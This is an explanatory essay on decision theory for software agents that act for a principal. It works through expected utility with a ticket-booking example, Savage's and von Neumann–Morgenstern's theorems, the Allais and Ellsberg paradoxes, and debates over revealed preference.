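# Preferences, utilities and decision rules for software agents that act for people

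## What an agent needs in order to choose for someone else

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Most decision theorists start with a person who chooses for herself and already prefers some options to others, and they work out what numbers would describe those preferences. A software agent that buys, books or bids for someone else cannot start there, because it has no preferences of its own. Before it can calculate anything, someone has to tell it what its principal (the person it chooses for) values and expects, or it has to infer these from evidence.

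Suppose an agent is choosing a ticket for a trip that may be cancelled. Ticket A costs 100 euros and is non-refundable. Ticket B costs 160 euros, but the principal gets back all but 20 euros if the trip is cancelled. Option C is to wait and pay 240 euros at the last minute if the trip goes ahead, or nothing if it doesn't.

| | Trip happens | Trip does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| A: buy the fixed ticket | pay 100 | pay 100 |
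| B: buy the refundable ticket | pay 160 | pay 20 |
| C: wait | pay 240 | pay 0 |

Each row is an *act*, something the agent could do. Each column is a *state*, one way the world might be, which neither the agent nor the principal controls. Each cell holds an *outcome*, the result of that act in that state. *Great Expectations. Part I* (Chu and Halpern, first presented in 2003) gives the standard formal definition of an act as a function from states to consequences (outcomes). Ticket A is then a constant function, with the same value in both states, and waiting maps "trip" to a bill of 240 euros and "no trip" to a bill of zero.

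A *preference relation* ranks the acts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, to prefer one option to another is to find it more desirable or more worth choosing, whether or not either is good. The basic relation is "at least as good as". If B is at least as good as A, and A is not at least as good as B, the principal strictly prefers B. If each is at least as good as the other, she is indifferent. The ranking may also have gaps. For example, she might be certain that waiting is better than ticket A but have no view on where B ranks.

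A *utility function* gives each outcome a value, usually a number, which is higher the more the principal wants that outcome. The simplest one for the tickets is minus the cost, so paying 100 euros has utility −100 and paying nothing has utility 0. This treats every euro alike, which real people may not do, but it is good enough to start with. *Probabilities* express how likely the principal thinks each state is. Suppose the trip has a 10% chance of happening.

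The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities over the states, weighted by the probabilities. In symbols, for an act $a$, a utility function $u$ and a probability $\Pr(s)$ for each state $s$,

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} \Pr(s) \times u(a(s)).$$

For the three options this gives

- A: 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × (−100) = −100
- B: 0.1 × (−160) + 0.9 × (−20) = −34
- C: 0.1 × (−240) + 0.9 × 0 = −24

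and so the agent should wait. Option C carries the largest possible bill in the table and still comes out best, because that bill is unlikely.

The calculation leaves out the value of the trip itself, but including it wouldn't change the ranking. If travelling is worth 500 euros to the principal whichever ticket she holds, every act gains 0.1 × 500 = 50. The best choice does depend on the chance of the trip, here 10%. Waiting has the highest expected utility when that chance is below 20%, ticket B when it is between 20% and about 57%, and ticket A when it is higher.

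### The rule and its inputs

Comparing acts by expected utility is one *decision rule* among many. In *Great Expectations. Part II*, Chu and Halpern define a decision rule as a function that takes a person's tastes (how much she values each outcome), and perhaps her beliefs (how likely she takes each state to be), and returns a preference relation on acts.

Their formal version separates two parts of the problem that an agent's builder also has to keep separate. The acts, states and consequences form the objective part, which they call the decision situation and which would be the same for any customer. Adding a utility function, and for some rules a measure of how likely the states are, turns the situation into a decision problem for one particular person. The agent can read most of the objective part off the seller's price list, but not the utility function or the likelihoods.

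The definition includes "perhaps" because some rules don't use beliefs. Maximin, for instance, ranks acts by their worst outcome. If utility is minus the cost, it ranks ticket A first, because A never costs more than 100 euros, while B can cost 160 and waiting can cost 240. The agent then buys a different ticket, even though the principal's tastes have not changed. So somebody has to settle the rule on the principal's behalf, along with her tastes and beliefs. Some rules also work only on certain problems. In Chu and Halpern's framework, standard expected utility ranks acts only when the utilities are real numbers and the beliefs form a probability measure.

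### The theorist's direction and the agent's

An agent applies a decision rule to tastes and beliefs to rank the possible acts, then takes the highest-ranked one. Decision theorists have mostly worked in the opposite direction, starting with the ranking and looking for tastes and beliefs that would produce it.

Their characteristic result is a *representation theorem*. Chu and Halpern describe the pattern these theorems share. The theorist fixes a rule and a set of conditions on preferences, then proves that a ranking meets the conditions exactly when the rule would produce that ranking from some set of tastes and beliefs. The best known is Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem for expected utility. A person whose preferences meet the conditions behaves *as if* she had put numbers on her tastes and beliefs and applied the rule to them, even if she has no such numbers in mind.

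Suppose a traveller choosing among these tickets would rather wait than buy B, and would rather buy B than A. A theorist who works backwards from this ranking, and already knows that her utility is minus the cost, can conclude only that her probability of travelling is below 20%. A theorist who doesn't know her utility can't conclude even that. For example, a man might mind each additional euro less than the one before, so that his utility is minus the square root of the cost. If he gives the trip a 30% chance, his expected utilities are about −4.6 for waiting, −6.9 for B and −10 for A. He therefore ranks the options in the same order as a woman whose utility is minus the cost and who gives the trip a 10% chance.

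These two people agree about all three tickets but would disagree about a fourth, a fixed ticket at 23 euros. She would take it, because waiting has an expected cost of 24 euros. He would keep waiting, because a certain bill of 23 euros has a utility of about −4.8 for him, while waiting has a utility of −4.6.

A theorist needs many more comparisons to tell such people apart. Savage assumed that the theorist has all of them, since in his set-up the person ranks every possible act, where an act is any function from states to consequences. *Great Expectations. Part I* (Chu and Halpern, 2004) calls this a rather strong assumption, because the person cannot perform many of those acts and some might be impossible for anyone.

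The builder of an agent doesn't have the principal's ranking. If the principal had already ranked the three tickets, the agent could buy the top one without any theory. Separating tastes from beliefs is useful because they carry over to new cases. With the same utility function and a new estimate of the probability, the agent can rank fares that its principal has never seen.

The theorist's results lend some support to this forward use. Decision theorists usually regard the conditions in these theorems as standards of rational choice. As Chu and Halpern note, the theorems then suggest that a person who really has a utility function and a probability measure should rank her options by expected utility if she wishes to appear rational. But this advice applies only if she really has them. A theorist who finds preferences that break the conditions learns that no tastes and beliefs fit them under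 that rule, whereas an agent with the wrong inputs gets no comparable warning. If its builder enters 30% where the principal believes 10%, B comes out at −62 and waiting at −72, and the agent buys B. Because the ranking is still orderly, no one can tell from the arithmetic that it isn't the principal's.

### Tastes in words, and probabilities that nobody can pin down

Expected utility requires a numerical utility for every outcome and a single probability for every state. Chu and Halpern thought this mattered particularly for software, because they doubted that designers of "software agents that make decisions on our behalf" should count on having either.

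Users may state their tastes in words such as "terrific" and "terrible". Suppose the principal calls paying nothing terrific, paying 20 euros good, 100 tolerable, 160 bad and 240 terrible. Her words rank the five outcomes, but the agent can't calculate expected utility from them, because that requires a weighted average and it can't add nine tenths of "terrific" to one tenth of "terrible".

A programmer's natural fix is to score the words from 0 for terrible up to 4 for terrific. At a 10% chance of travelling, waiting scores 3.6, B scores 2.8 and A scores 2, which is the same order as before. At 30%, waiting still scores higher than B, by 2.8 to 2.4, but B is better if utility is minus the cost. Both utility functions are consistent with everything the principal said. By spacing the words evenly, the programmer added an assumption about her tastes that she never stated.

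Their other reason concerns beliefs. The information a system can obtain may not single out one probability, in which case a set of probability measures may describe that information better. Suppose the agent can establish only that the chance of the trip is between 5% and 30%. If utility is minus the cost, waiting has an expected utility of −12 at 5% and −72 at 30%, while B has −27 and −62. Waiting is therefore better at the low end and B at the high end. Ticket A is always worse than both, at −100, so the agent can discard it, but it doesn't have enough evidence to choose between waiting and B.

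Chu and Halpern consider such a case, in which the chooser is unsure which of two probability measures is right. One option they describe is to count an act as at least as good as another only when its expected utility is at least as high under both measures. Applied to the two ends of the range, this rule leaves B and waiting unranked, but the agent still has to choose. Whoever builds the agent must then specify whether it chooses one anyway, goes back to the principal, or looks for better evidence about the trip.

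Chu and Halpern's own proposal was a generalised expected utility, which replaces addition and multiplication with operations that need not work on numbers. *Generalized Expected Utility as a Universal Decision Rule* (Fargier and Pomeret-Coquot, 2024) has since extended it to cover more rules. In the conclusion of their revised paper, Chu and Halpern say the software designer must still find suitable ways to combine likelihoods with tastes and to compare the results. This is only a suggestion, since the two papers consist of definitions and proofs, and Chu and Halpern did not try the idea on a working agent or a real user. They also take the user's tastes as given, in whatever form, and do not address how a designer would learn them.

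An agent can learn its principal's preferences by asking her, observing what she does, or using data about other people. It could ask her how much she would pay to avoid a 10% risk of a 240-euro bill. It could look through her past bookings, though a habit of buying refundable fares is hard to interpret, since it may come from a dislike of large bills or from plans that often change. Or it could begin with what other travellers in her position have chosen. Viappiani, Pu and Faltings, in *Acquiring User Preferences for Personal Agents*, argue that a personal agent has to combine the preferences people state with hidden ones that it infers from context or from other users, because people are not good at describing their own decision criteria. Data about others is available before the principal has answered a question or bought a ticket, but at that stage it can describe only travellers like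 her.

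## Deriving utilities and probabilities from preferences

The two travellers ranked the tickets the same way, though she had a 10% chance of travelling and he had a 30% chance. This shows why it is hard to infer utilities and probabilities from choices when the theorist knows neither the person's tastes nor their beliefs.

### Ramsey's coin

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, found a way round this in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He began by using only the principal's choices to find an event that she thinks exactly as likely as not. Suppose she would rather pay nothing than pay 100 euros, and she can choose between two bets on a coin toss. In the first, she pays nothing on heads and 100 euros on tails. In the second, she pays 100 euros on heads and nothing on tails. If she doesn't mind which bet she gets, she must think heads and tails equally likely. The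 theorist can therefore assign each a probability of one half, knowing only that she prefers one bill to the other.

He can use the coin to measure those tastes. Suppose she finds paying 170 euros for certain exactly as good as a toss between paying nothing and paying 240. Then the utility of paying 170 euros is halfway between the utilities of the other two. If he assigns 1 to paying nothing and 0 to paying 240, paying 170 gets 0.5. He can use further tosses to find the utilities of as many other amounts as he wants. Suppose they give a bill of 50 euros a utility of 0.9.

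Now he can measure her belief about the trip. Suppose she finds waiting, with its bill of 240 euros or nothing, exactly as good as a certain bill of 50 euros. If $p$ is her probability of travelling, then

$$0.9 = p \times 0 + (1-p) \times 1,$$

so $p$ is 0.1.

The coin is useful only because she doesn't care how it lands, apart from the money. Ramsey called such a proposition ethically neutral, and philosophers have often questioned the notion. Ramsey left much of the theory unfinished. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, quotes his excuse that completing it would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". Bradley still thinks parts of Ramsey's work surpass that of later decision theorists.

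Ramsey also changed his mind about what degrees of belief are. In the essay he treated a degree of belief as a psychological fact about a person, but in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

### Gambles with known odds

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had an easier task, because in their 1947 theorem the person chooses among *lotteries*, which give each outcome a known probability. The theorem assumes four axioms about her preferences.

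She can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If she finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, she finds L at least as good as N (transitivity). If she ranks L above M and M above N, some lottery that gives either L or N is exactly as good to her as M (continuity). If she finds L and M equally good, she also finds a 30% chance of L and otherwise N exactly as good as a 30% chance of M and otherwise N, and the same goes for any other percentage and any N (independence).

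Continuity is a stronger assumption than it looks. Bradley's later survey, *Decision Theory: A Formal Philosophical Introduction* (2014), summarises it as "everything can be traded off if the probabilities are right". Someone who would pay 20 euros to avoid any chance of a 240-euro bill, however small, violates this axiom, and no ordinary utility function can represent her preferences.

If the principal's preferences satisfy the axioms, the theorist can construct her utilities from them. He assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome (paying nothing) and 0 to the worst (paying 240 euros). For each bill in between, he finds the gamble between these two outcomes that she considers exactly as good as paying the bill for certain. The bill's utility is the probability of paying nothing in that gamble.

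| Certain bill | Chance of paying nothing in the equally good gamble | Chance of paying 240 | Utility | Average bill in that gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 97% | 3% | 0.97 | 7.20 |
| 100 | 75% | 25% | 0.75 | 60 |
| 160 | 55% | 45% | 0.55 | 108 |
| 240 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 240 |

Because of independence, she can replace any bill inside a larger gamble with its equivalent from the table. If the chance of travel is 10%, ticket B gives her a 10% chance of paying 160 euros and a 90% chance of paying 20. She replaces the 160-euro bill with a gamble that has a 55% chance of paying nothing, and the 20-euro bill with one that has a 97% chance of paying nothing. Her overall chance of paying nothing is then 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.928. So B is exactly as good to her as a 92.8% chance of paying nothing and a 7.2% chance of paying 240.

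Waiting is already a gamble of that form, with a 90% chance of paying nothing. Ticket A is worth a 75% chance. Since she prefers a bigger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one, she ranks them

- B: 0.928
- C: 0.900
- A: 0.750

and the agent should buy ticket B, where before it would have waited. The calculation also explains why expected utility is an average. On this scale, an act's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome in the two-outcome gamble that she finds equally good.

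### What risk aversion has done

Ticket B still costs more on average, 34 euros against 24 for waiting, but the principal is now *risk-averse*, meaning that she would rather pay a certain sum than face a gamble with the same average cost. She would even pay more than the average cost to avoid a gamble. The last column of the table shows that she is indifferent between paying 20 euros for certain and facing a gamble that costs 7.20 on average, and between paying 100 for certain and facing one that costs 60 on average.

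The spacing of her utilities reflects this attitude. Raising her bill from 0 to 20 euros lowers her utility by 0.0015 per euro, while raising it from 160 to 240 lowers it by almost 0.007 per euro. Compared with waiting, ticket B gives her 0.03 less utility if the trip falls through and 0.55 more if it happens. At a 10% chance of travel, weighting each by its probability gives a loss of 0.027 and a gain of 0.055, so B is better than waiting. With utility equal to minus the cost, waiting was the best option up to a 20% chance of travel. With her utilities, it is best only up to about 5%, and B is best from there to about 52%.

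A utility of 0.75 for the 100-euro bill could mean that each further euro she pays hurts her more than the last, because her money is running short, or that she dislikes taking chances. We can't tell which from her choices between gambles, and Bradley reports that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen objected to the method on this ground. Its defenders reply that nobody has made clear what the value of money would be apart from attitudes to risk. Bradley accepts that the two are different but thinks no one has yet fully shown how to separate them. The difference doesn't matter for choosing a ticket at known odds, because the ranking is the same either way.

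The endpoints 1 and 0 were arbitrary. Subtracting 1 from every utility and multiplying by 240 gives the five bills utilities of 0, −7.2, −60, −108 and −240. Ticket B now scores −17.28, waiting −24 and ticket A −60, in the same order as before. The theorist may add any constant or multiply by any positive number, but must preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. On either scale, going from a bill of 160 to one of 240 is 2.75 times as bad as going from 100 to 160.

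### Savage's six postulates

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given, so it doesn't explain where the 10% comes from. Unlike a casino's odds, the odds that a particular meeting will go ahead aren't published anywhere. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage started only with a person's preferences among acts and derived both her probabilities and her utilities from them. Bradley credits him with the first rigorous derivation of the two together.

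*Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) restates the postulates in modern notation. They are as follows in words, with tickets and bets as examples.

- P1 (ordering). She can rank any two acts, and her ranking is transitive. If she prefers B to waiting and waiting to A, she prefers B to A.
- P2 (the sure-thing principle). If two acts have the same outcome in some event, it makes no difference to her choice between them what that outcome is. Imagine that in a rail strike she would pay 20 euros whether she had bought B or waited, and that she prefers B. If the bill in a strike went up to 100 euros for both, she would have to go on preferring B.
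- P3 (monotonicity). She ranks outcomes in the same way whatever event they occur in, leaving aside events to which she gives no chance. She would rather pay 20 euros than 100, so cutting a bill from 100 to 20 improves an act, whether the cut applies when the trip happens or when it falls through.
- P4 (beliefs do not depend on prizes). Suppose she would rather win 100 euros if it rains tomorrow than win 100 euros if the trip happens. Then she would also rather bet on rain when the prize is 10 euros, or a box of chocolates.
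- P5 (non-triviality). She prefers at least one outcome to another. The choices of someone who truly didn't mind what she paid would tell the theorist nothing.
- P6 (small events). If she prefers one act to another, the theorist can divide the states into finitely many events so unlikely that changing what either act yields in any one of them does not reverse her preference. Say she prefers B to waiting. Now someone adds a clause to B under which she pays 240 euros if a coin lands heads twenty times running, a chance of about one in a million. She should still prefer B, and if she doesn't, some longer run of heads will be unlikely enough.

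Savage had a seventh postulate for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes, which isn't needed for the tickets. In 2020 Lorenz Hartmann proved that P3 follows from the other six postulates, including the seventh. Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023) then showed that none of those six follows from the other five.

Economists now mostly use "sure-thing principle" as a name for P2. Savage introduced the principle more loosely, as an informal idea of dominance meant to motivate both P2 and P3 (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023, *The Sure-Thing Principle*).

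### From bets to a probability, and then to utilities

To find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely, Savage asks which she would rather bet on for the same prize. His axiom P4 requires her choice to be the same whatever the prize is, which makes the test fair.

Turning "more likely" into a number requires a standard of comparison, such as a drum of 100 numbered balls from which someone will draw one. If the principal doesn't mind which ball carries a prize of 100 euros, she thinks all 100 equally likely to be drawn. P2 extends this to groups of balls. If she is indifferent between betting on ball 1 and betting on ball 2, she is also indifferent between betting on balls 1 and 3 and betting on balls 2 and 3, because ball 3 pays the same in both bets. Each ball therefore has probability 1/100, and any ten of them together have probability 1/10.

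Next he offers her a choice between winning the prize if the trip happens and winning it if the ball comes from a chosen group. She prefers to bet on the trip when the group is balls 1 to 9, and on the balls when it is 1 to 11. With balls 1 to 10 she is indifferent. The theorist can infer from these choices, without asking her for a probability, that her probability of travelling is 10%, provided that 100 euros is worth as much to her when she travels as when she stays at home.

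Once the theorist has the person's probabilities, he can treat every act as a lottery. Waiting becomes a 10% chance of paying 240 euros and a 90% chance of paying nothing. Savage showed that preferences that satisfy his postulates also satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for lotteries, so the theorist can use the same construction to find her utilities.

Abdellaoui and Wakker consider this route roundabout. It also requires Savage to assume a continuum of events, which rules out any problem with finitely many states. They derive expected utility directly, after replacing P6 with two weaker conditions. One excludes an infinite series of equally likely, non-overlapping events that each have some chance of happening. The other requires, roughly, that if an act is worse than a rival but improving its outcome throughout an event would make it better, then improving the outcome on some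 part of the event would make the two equally good. Their theorem covers some finite cases, such as bets with a single prize on equally likely states. The ticket problem on its own still fails the second condition, because no part of "the trip does not happen" is exactly as likely as "the trip happens". It needs the drum of balls, or something like it, to supply events with the right probabilities.

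### What the theorem proves

Take acts with finitely many outcomes, a rich enough stock of events, and P6. Then a person's preferences satisfy P1 to P5 exactly when there is a probability measure $P$, divisible as finely as one likes, and a utility function $U$ such that she finds act $f$ at least as good as act $g$ if and only if

$$\sum_{s} P(s)\,U(f(s)) \;\ge\; \sum_{s} P(s)\,U(g(s)).$$

(With infinitely many states, the sum runs over the finitely many events on which an act's outcome stays the same.)

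According to Chu and Halpern's summary of the standard results, if two pairs of probabilities and utilities both represent the same preferences in this form, the probabilities are equal and the utilities differ only in their zero point and unit. A theorist who knew the whole preference ranking could therefore tell the woman who gives her trip a 10% chance from the man who gives his a 30% chance.

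Chu and Halpern proved that every preference relation on acts has a representation in their generalised expected utility, even if it satisfies none of Savage's postulates, so it is unremarkable that a person's preferences have a representation. Savage's theorem matters because it gives conditions under which real numbers, combined by ordinary addition and multiplication, are enough to represent them.

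### The price

Savage has to assume that the person ranks every possible act, including those nobody offers. With two states and five possible bills, there are 25 such acts, and the seller offers three of them. Adding the drum gives 200 states, two for each ball (one with the trip and one without), so there are 5 to the power of 200 acts, a number with 140 digits.

The number of acts is perhaps the lesser problem, since the theorist could argue that the person only needs to be *able* to rank any pair she is asked about. But some of the acts make no sense. If we describe the outcome "pay 160 euros" more fully, for example as "pay 160 euros and meet the client in person", then Savage's set of acts includes one that yields this outcome in the state where the trip does not happen. It is unclear what it would mean to prefer that act to another.

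Robert Aumann, the game theorist, raised an objection of this kind in a 1971 letter to Savage. Savage replied that such acts need not be available to anyone and that they serve "something like construction lines in geometry". A person can say whether an act would be attractive without being able to perform it. Bradley finds this reply too quick and offers life insurance as a counterexample. A payout when the policyholder is dead is a different outcome from a payout when she is alive, so a careful description has to include which it is. The theory then requires her to rank an act that yields "the policy pays out and she is dead" in a state in which she is alive. Bradley's objection seems right to me, because that combination is contradictory and she can't imagine it.

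Completeness, the part of P1 under which she can rank any two acts, is also hard to defend as a requirement of rationality. People often have no view on a pair of options and don't need one. Bradley adds that forming a view can even be wrong, for instance when decisive information is about to arrive. He thinks the best case for completeness is that a person should at least be able to fill the gaps in her ranking without giving up preferences she already holds.

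P2 is sound only under another hidden condition, that the choice of act does not affect how likely the states are. Tickets can easily break this condition, since someone holding a non-refundable ticket may travel when she would otherwise have stayed at home. To know whether P2 applies to her, the theorist must know whether she thinks the ticket affects her chance of travelling, but her beliefs are what he is trying to derive. Bradley calls this a fundamental difficulty and says that the literature has almost entirely ignored it.

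Richard Jeffrey's rival theory avoids both the impossible acts and this condition on P2. He considers only acts that the person believes she can perform, and lets the probabilities of what follows depend on the act. But in his theory the same preferences can fit more than one probability measure, and Bradley suspects that this is why economists have been slow to adopt it.

### Allais: a certain million

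The French economist Maurice Allais attacked the theory in 1953 with a pair of choices. The prizes below, in dollars, are from Bradley's version, with the drum of 100 balls added to produce the probabilities.

| | Ball 1 | Balls 2 to 11 | Balls 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| II | 0 | 5 million | 1 million |
| III | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| IV | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

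Allais guessed that many people would choose I over II and IV over III, and numerous experiments have confirmed this. No utility function fits both choices. Within each pair, balls 12 to 100 pay the same under both options, so they don't affect the comparison. Both pairs reduce to the same choice between a million dollars on eleven balls and five million on ten of them, so someone who prefers the million in the first pair has to prefer it in the second. The usual choices therefore violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom and, when a draw from the drum determines the prizes, Savage's P2.

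Savage thought the choices were a mistake, though he admitted in *The Foundations of Statistics* that he had at first made them himself. He then laid the prizes out by numbered lottery tickets, much as in the table, and saw that the two pairs differed only in the column that cancels. He reversed his second choice and felt that he had corrected an error. But Bradley notes that many experimental subjects keep to their choices even after someone points out the conflict.

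Bradley explores two ways of defending the axiom without accusing those people of error. One is that the table leaves out regret. A person who picks II and draws ball 1 has given up a certain million and will regret it, whereas a person who picks IV and wins nothing would probably have won nothing anyway. If regret is part of the outcome, winning nothing under II differs from winning nothing under IV, and the choices no longer conflict. The other defence is based on expectations. Someone offered I already thinks of herself as a millionaire, so for her winning nothing means losing a million dollars.

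Bradley acknowledges that both defences have drawbacks. If a theorist may redescribe the outcomes whenever a choice looks inconsistent, the theory becomes very hard to test. And if preferences change with the options available, choices in one situation are a poor guide to choices in another.

### Ellsberg: an urn with unknown contents

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example concerns beliefs. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. The prizes are again in dollars.

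| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| III | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| IV | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Many people prefer I to II, since they know how many red balls there are, and prefer IV to III, since they know that 60 balls are black or yellow. The two bets in each pair pay the same if a yellow ball is drawn, so by P2 anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV. No single probability measure fits both choices either, because by Savage's test, preferring I to II shows that a person thinks red more likely than black, and preferring IV to III shows that they think black more likely than red.

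Ellsberg thought the postulates were at fault. He reported that some thoughtful people, including Savage, wanted to keep their choices even after seeing that they conflicted with the postulates. On this view, a person may reasonably treat a known chance differently from one she can only guess at, and a single probability cannot represent that difference.

Giving her a probability for each possible mix of balls in the urn doesn't solve the problem if she then averages in the ordinary way. Bradley observes that, in general, weighting expected utilities by such second-order probabilities is equivalent to using one averaged probability. If she treats black and yellow alike, the average for black is 30 balls out of 90, the same as for red, so she should be indifferent between I and II.

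Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, argued in 1961 that the choices are mistaken. In his argument, a fair coin decides which bet she gets. Under one plan she gets I on heads and IV on tails, and under the other she gets II on heads and III on tails. She prefers the first plan's bet whichever way the coin lands, so it seems she should prefer the first plan. Yet whatever ball is drawn, each plan gives her exactly a 50% chance of 100 dollars. She can reject the argument by denying that preferring each half of a plan commits her to preferring the whole, but that means rejecting independence, the axiom that Allais had already put in doubt.

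## Why theorists start from preferences, and what an agent still lacks

Allais and Ellsberg cast doubt on some of the conditions that preferences are supposed to meet. Most theorists still start from preferences and derive utilities and probabilities from them, mainly because they can observe a person's choices but not her desires or expectations.

### Preferences as patterns of choice

Economists call the doctrine behind this *revealed preference*, and Paul Samuelson started it with a 1938 paper on consumer demand. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, explains that economists of the time widely thought utility couldn't be measured, and that Samuelson wanted to derive their results about demand from restrictions on what people choose, without mentioning utility. For the tickets, one such restriction is that someone who picks B when she could have A never picks A when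 she could have B. Samuelson couldn't recover the whole theory of demand this way, but Hendrik Houthakker did in 1950 by adding restrictions that also rule out cycles, such as choosing B over C, C over A and A over B. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices.

The effort to remove utility from economics ended up producing tools for calculating it. Economists now fit a utility function to the choices people make from some menus and use it to predict what they will choose from others. An agent has much the same task when it has seen its principal's past bookings and must pick among new fares.

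The doctrine also has a stronger, *behaviourist* form, in which "the principal prefers B to A" means only that she chooses B, or would choose it, when A is also on offer. Her utilities and probabilities are then a compact record of such choices. On the *mentalist* view, utilities and probabilities are real features of her mind. According to Okasha's *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2015), philosophers typically take the mentalist view and economists the behaviourist one.

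The behaviourist reading gives the numbers a definite meaning. A utility of 0.75 for a bill of 100 euros only records which gamble she finds exactly as good as paying the bill, whereas it would be unclear what 0.75 meant as a measure of a feeling. The link to choices also makes the theory testable, because theorists can't assign new utilities after every choice. Allais found a pair of choices that no single utility function fits. A theorist who talks only about choices also needn't take a view on what goes on in anyone's head.

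In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) used this last point against colleagues who wanted to bring psychology and neuroscience into economics. They argued that economic models are about choices, so evidence about anything else, such as the brain, can't refute them. A commentator on Econlib (2006) agreed with the general principle, since no study of cats could disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but complained that Gul and Pesendorfer came close to separating the fields by definition. *How mindless is standard economics really?* disputes their account of economics, arguing that the standard theory has content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal, and that economists do use evidence other than choices.

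In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, the philosopher Thoma (2021) gives the behaviourist reading a different defence. She thinks choices have too many kinds of cause for decision theory to be tied to one, though she doesn't deny that they have mental causes. People choose from habit, on impulse, out of obligation or after long thought, and researchers have also applied the theory successfully to rats and pigeons. If a preference is just a consistent pattern of choice, the theory covers all these cases.

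It would also cover software. A booking program that always buys the refundable fare has preferences in this sense, but only because somebody programmed it to buy that fare, so its builder can't consult those preferences to decide what to program.

### The case for real mental states

The mentalists reply that scientists rely on unobservable things all the time. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences and beliefs to electrons and electromagnetic fields. Nobody sees an electron, but physicists accept that electrons exist because theories that include them explain what people do see. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, thinks economists were right to want testable theories but wrong to infer that they had to avoid subjective states.

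Thoma objects that the preferences in the theory are too detailed to be ordinary mental states. In her example, a woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. No ranking of "coffee" and "tea" fits both choices. The theorist has to rank options such as "coffee on a day without a meeting" and "tea before a meeting", and include every other circumstance that would change the woman's choice. Thoma doubts that people form attitudes to options described so finely. The woman's liking for coffee and her wish to stay calm explain the two choices.

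Dietrich and List are *functionalists*, who identify a mental state by its causes and effects. Beck uses this idea to answer Thoma, arguing that whatever process makes the woman take coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings can count as her preference, even if she is never aware of most of it. He adds that the mentalist can explain how a utility function can fit the data and still be wrong. If an observer sees her only on ordinary days, a function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every choice observed, but it misdescribes the process that produces her choices.

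This is a danger for an agent that learns from old bookings, but it doesn't favour the mentalists as clearly as Beck suggests. A behaviourist who counts the choices a person *would* make can also say that the function is wrong, because it gives the wrong answer for days with meetings. Clarke, in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, argues that functionalist claims about preferences reduce to claims about which inputs lead to which choices. If he is right, mentalists and behaviourists disagree less than they think.

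Theorists also disagree about whether revealed preferences can explain choices. Critics object that if preferring B just means choosing B, then "she chose B because she preferred it" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection relies on the wrong account of explanation, and that a theory can explain choices by unifying many of them under one pattern. This dispute matters less to an agent's builder, who wants the agent to buy the right ticket whether or not anyone can explain the principal's choice.

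### Choices and beliefs

Hausman's other objection, which matters a good deal to the builder, is that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believed. For example, the risk-averse principal from the previous section gives the trip a 10% chance and ranks B above waiting, by 0.928 to 0.900. If the website hides the refund, she will think B costs 160 euros in every case, which is worth only 0.55 to her, and she will wait. An observer who knows about the refund and assumes she does too will conclude that she prefers waiting to a refundable ticket, and an agent that learns from this will make the wrong choice for her next time.

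Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that economists must describe the options as the chooser sees them, but calls this a limited mentalism that leaves preference itself behavioural. According to Beck, Thoma's proposal requires the description to be consistent with what the chooser believes about the options, and to include any feature the chooser perceives whose presence or absence would change the choice.

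Beck thinks economists can't apply the second condition without finding out what motivates the principal, which is the information that Thoma hoped to do without. The refund belongs in the description of ticket B because the principal cares about refunds, whereas she probably doesn't care about the colour of the logo. Beck seems right that the information is the same, whatever economists call it. Either way, a booking record is not enough, because an agent also needs to know what its principal thought she was buying.

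### What a representation theorem leaves open

If a person's preferences satisfy Savage's postulates, a theorist can work out probabilities and utilities that represent them. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that Savage's theorem shows only that her preferences match those of a possible person who has the corresponding beliefs and desires and maximises expected utility. It doesn't show that she has those beliefs and desires herself, just as the fact that a cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller doesn't show that it is one.

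Their main example is a Sherlock Holmes who starts out as an expected-utility maximiser. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler and is confident he knows how, yet he still chooses to keep her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and desires because it uses only his preferences. Ruling out this bizarre case requires a further assumption connecting preferences to states of mind.

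If that assumption is a factual claim about people, the evidence is against it. Many people would drive across town to save 10 dollars on a 50-dollar grocery bill, but not to save 10 dollars on a 2,295-dollar computer. Experimenters have found regular violations of the theorems' conditions, as in Allais's choices. Meacham and Weisberg also reject the weaker claim that the derived numbers are approximately right, on the grounds that rival theories of choice approximate people better. No one has studied people whose preferences meet all the conditions, so there is no evidence that the numbers would be right for them either.

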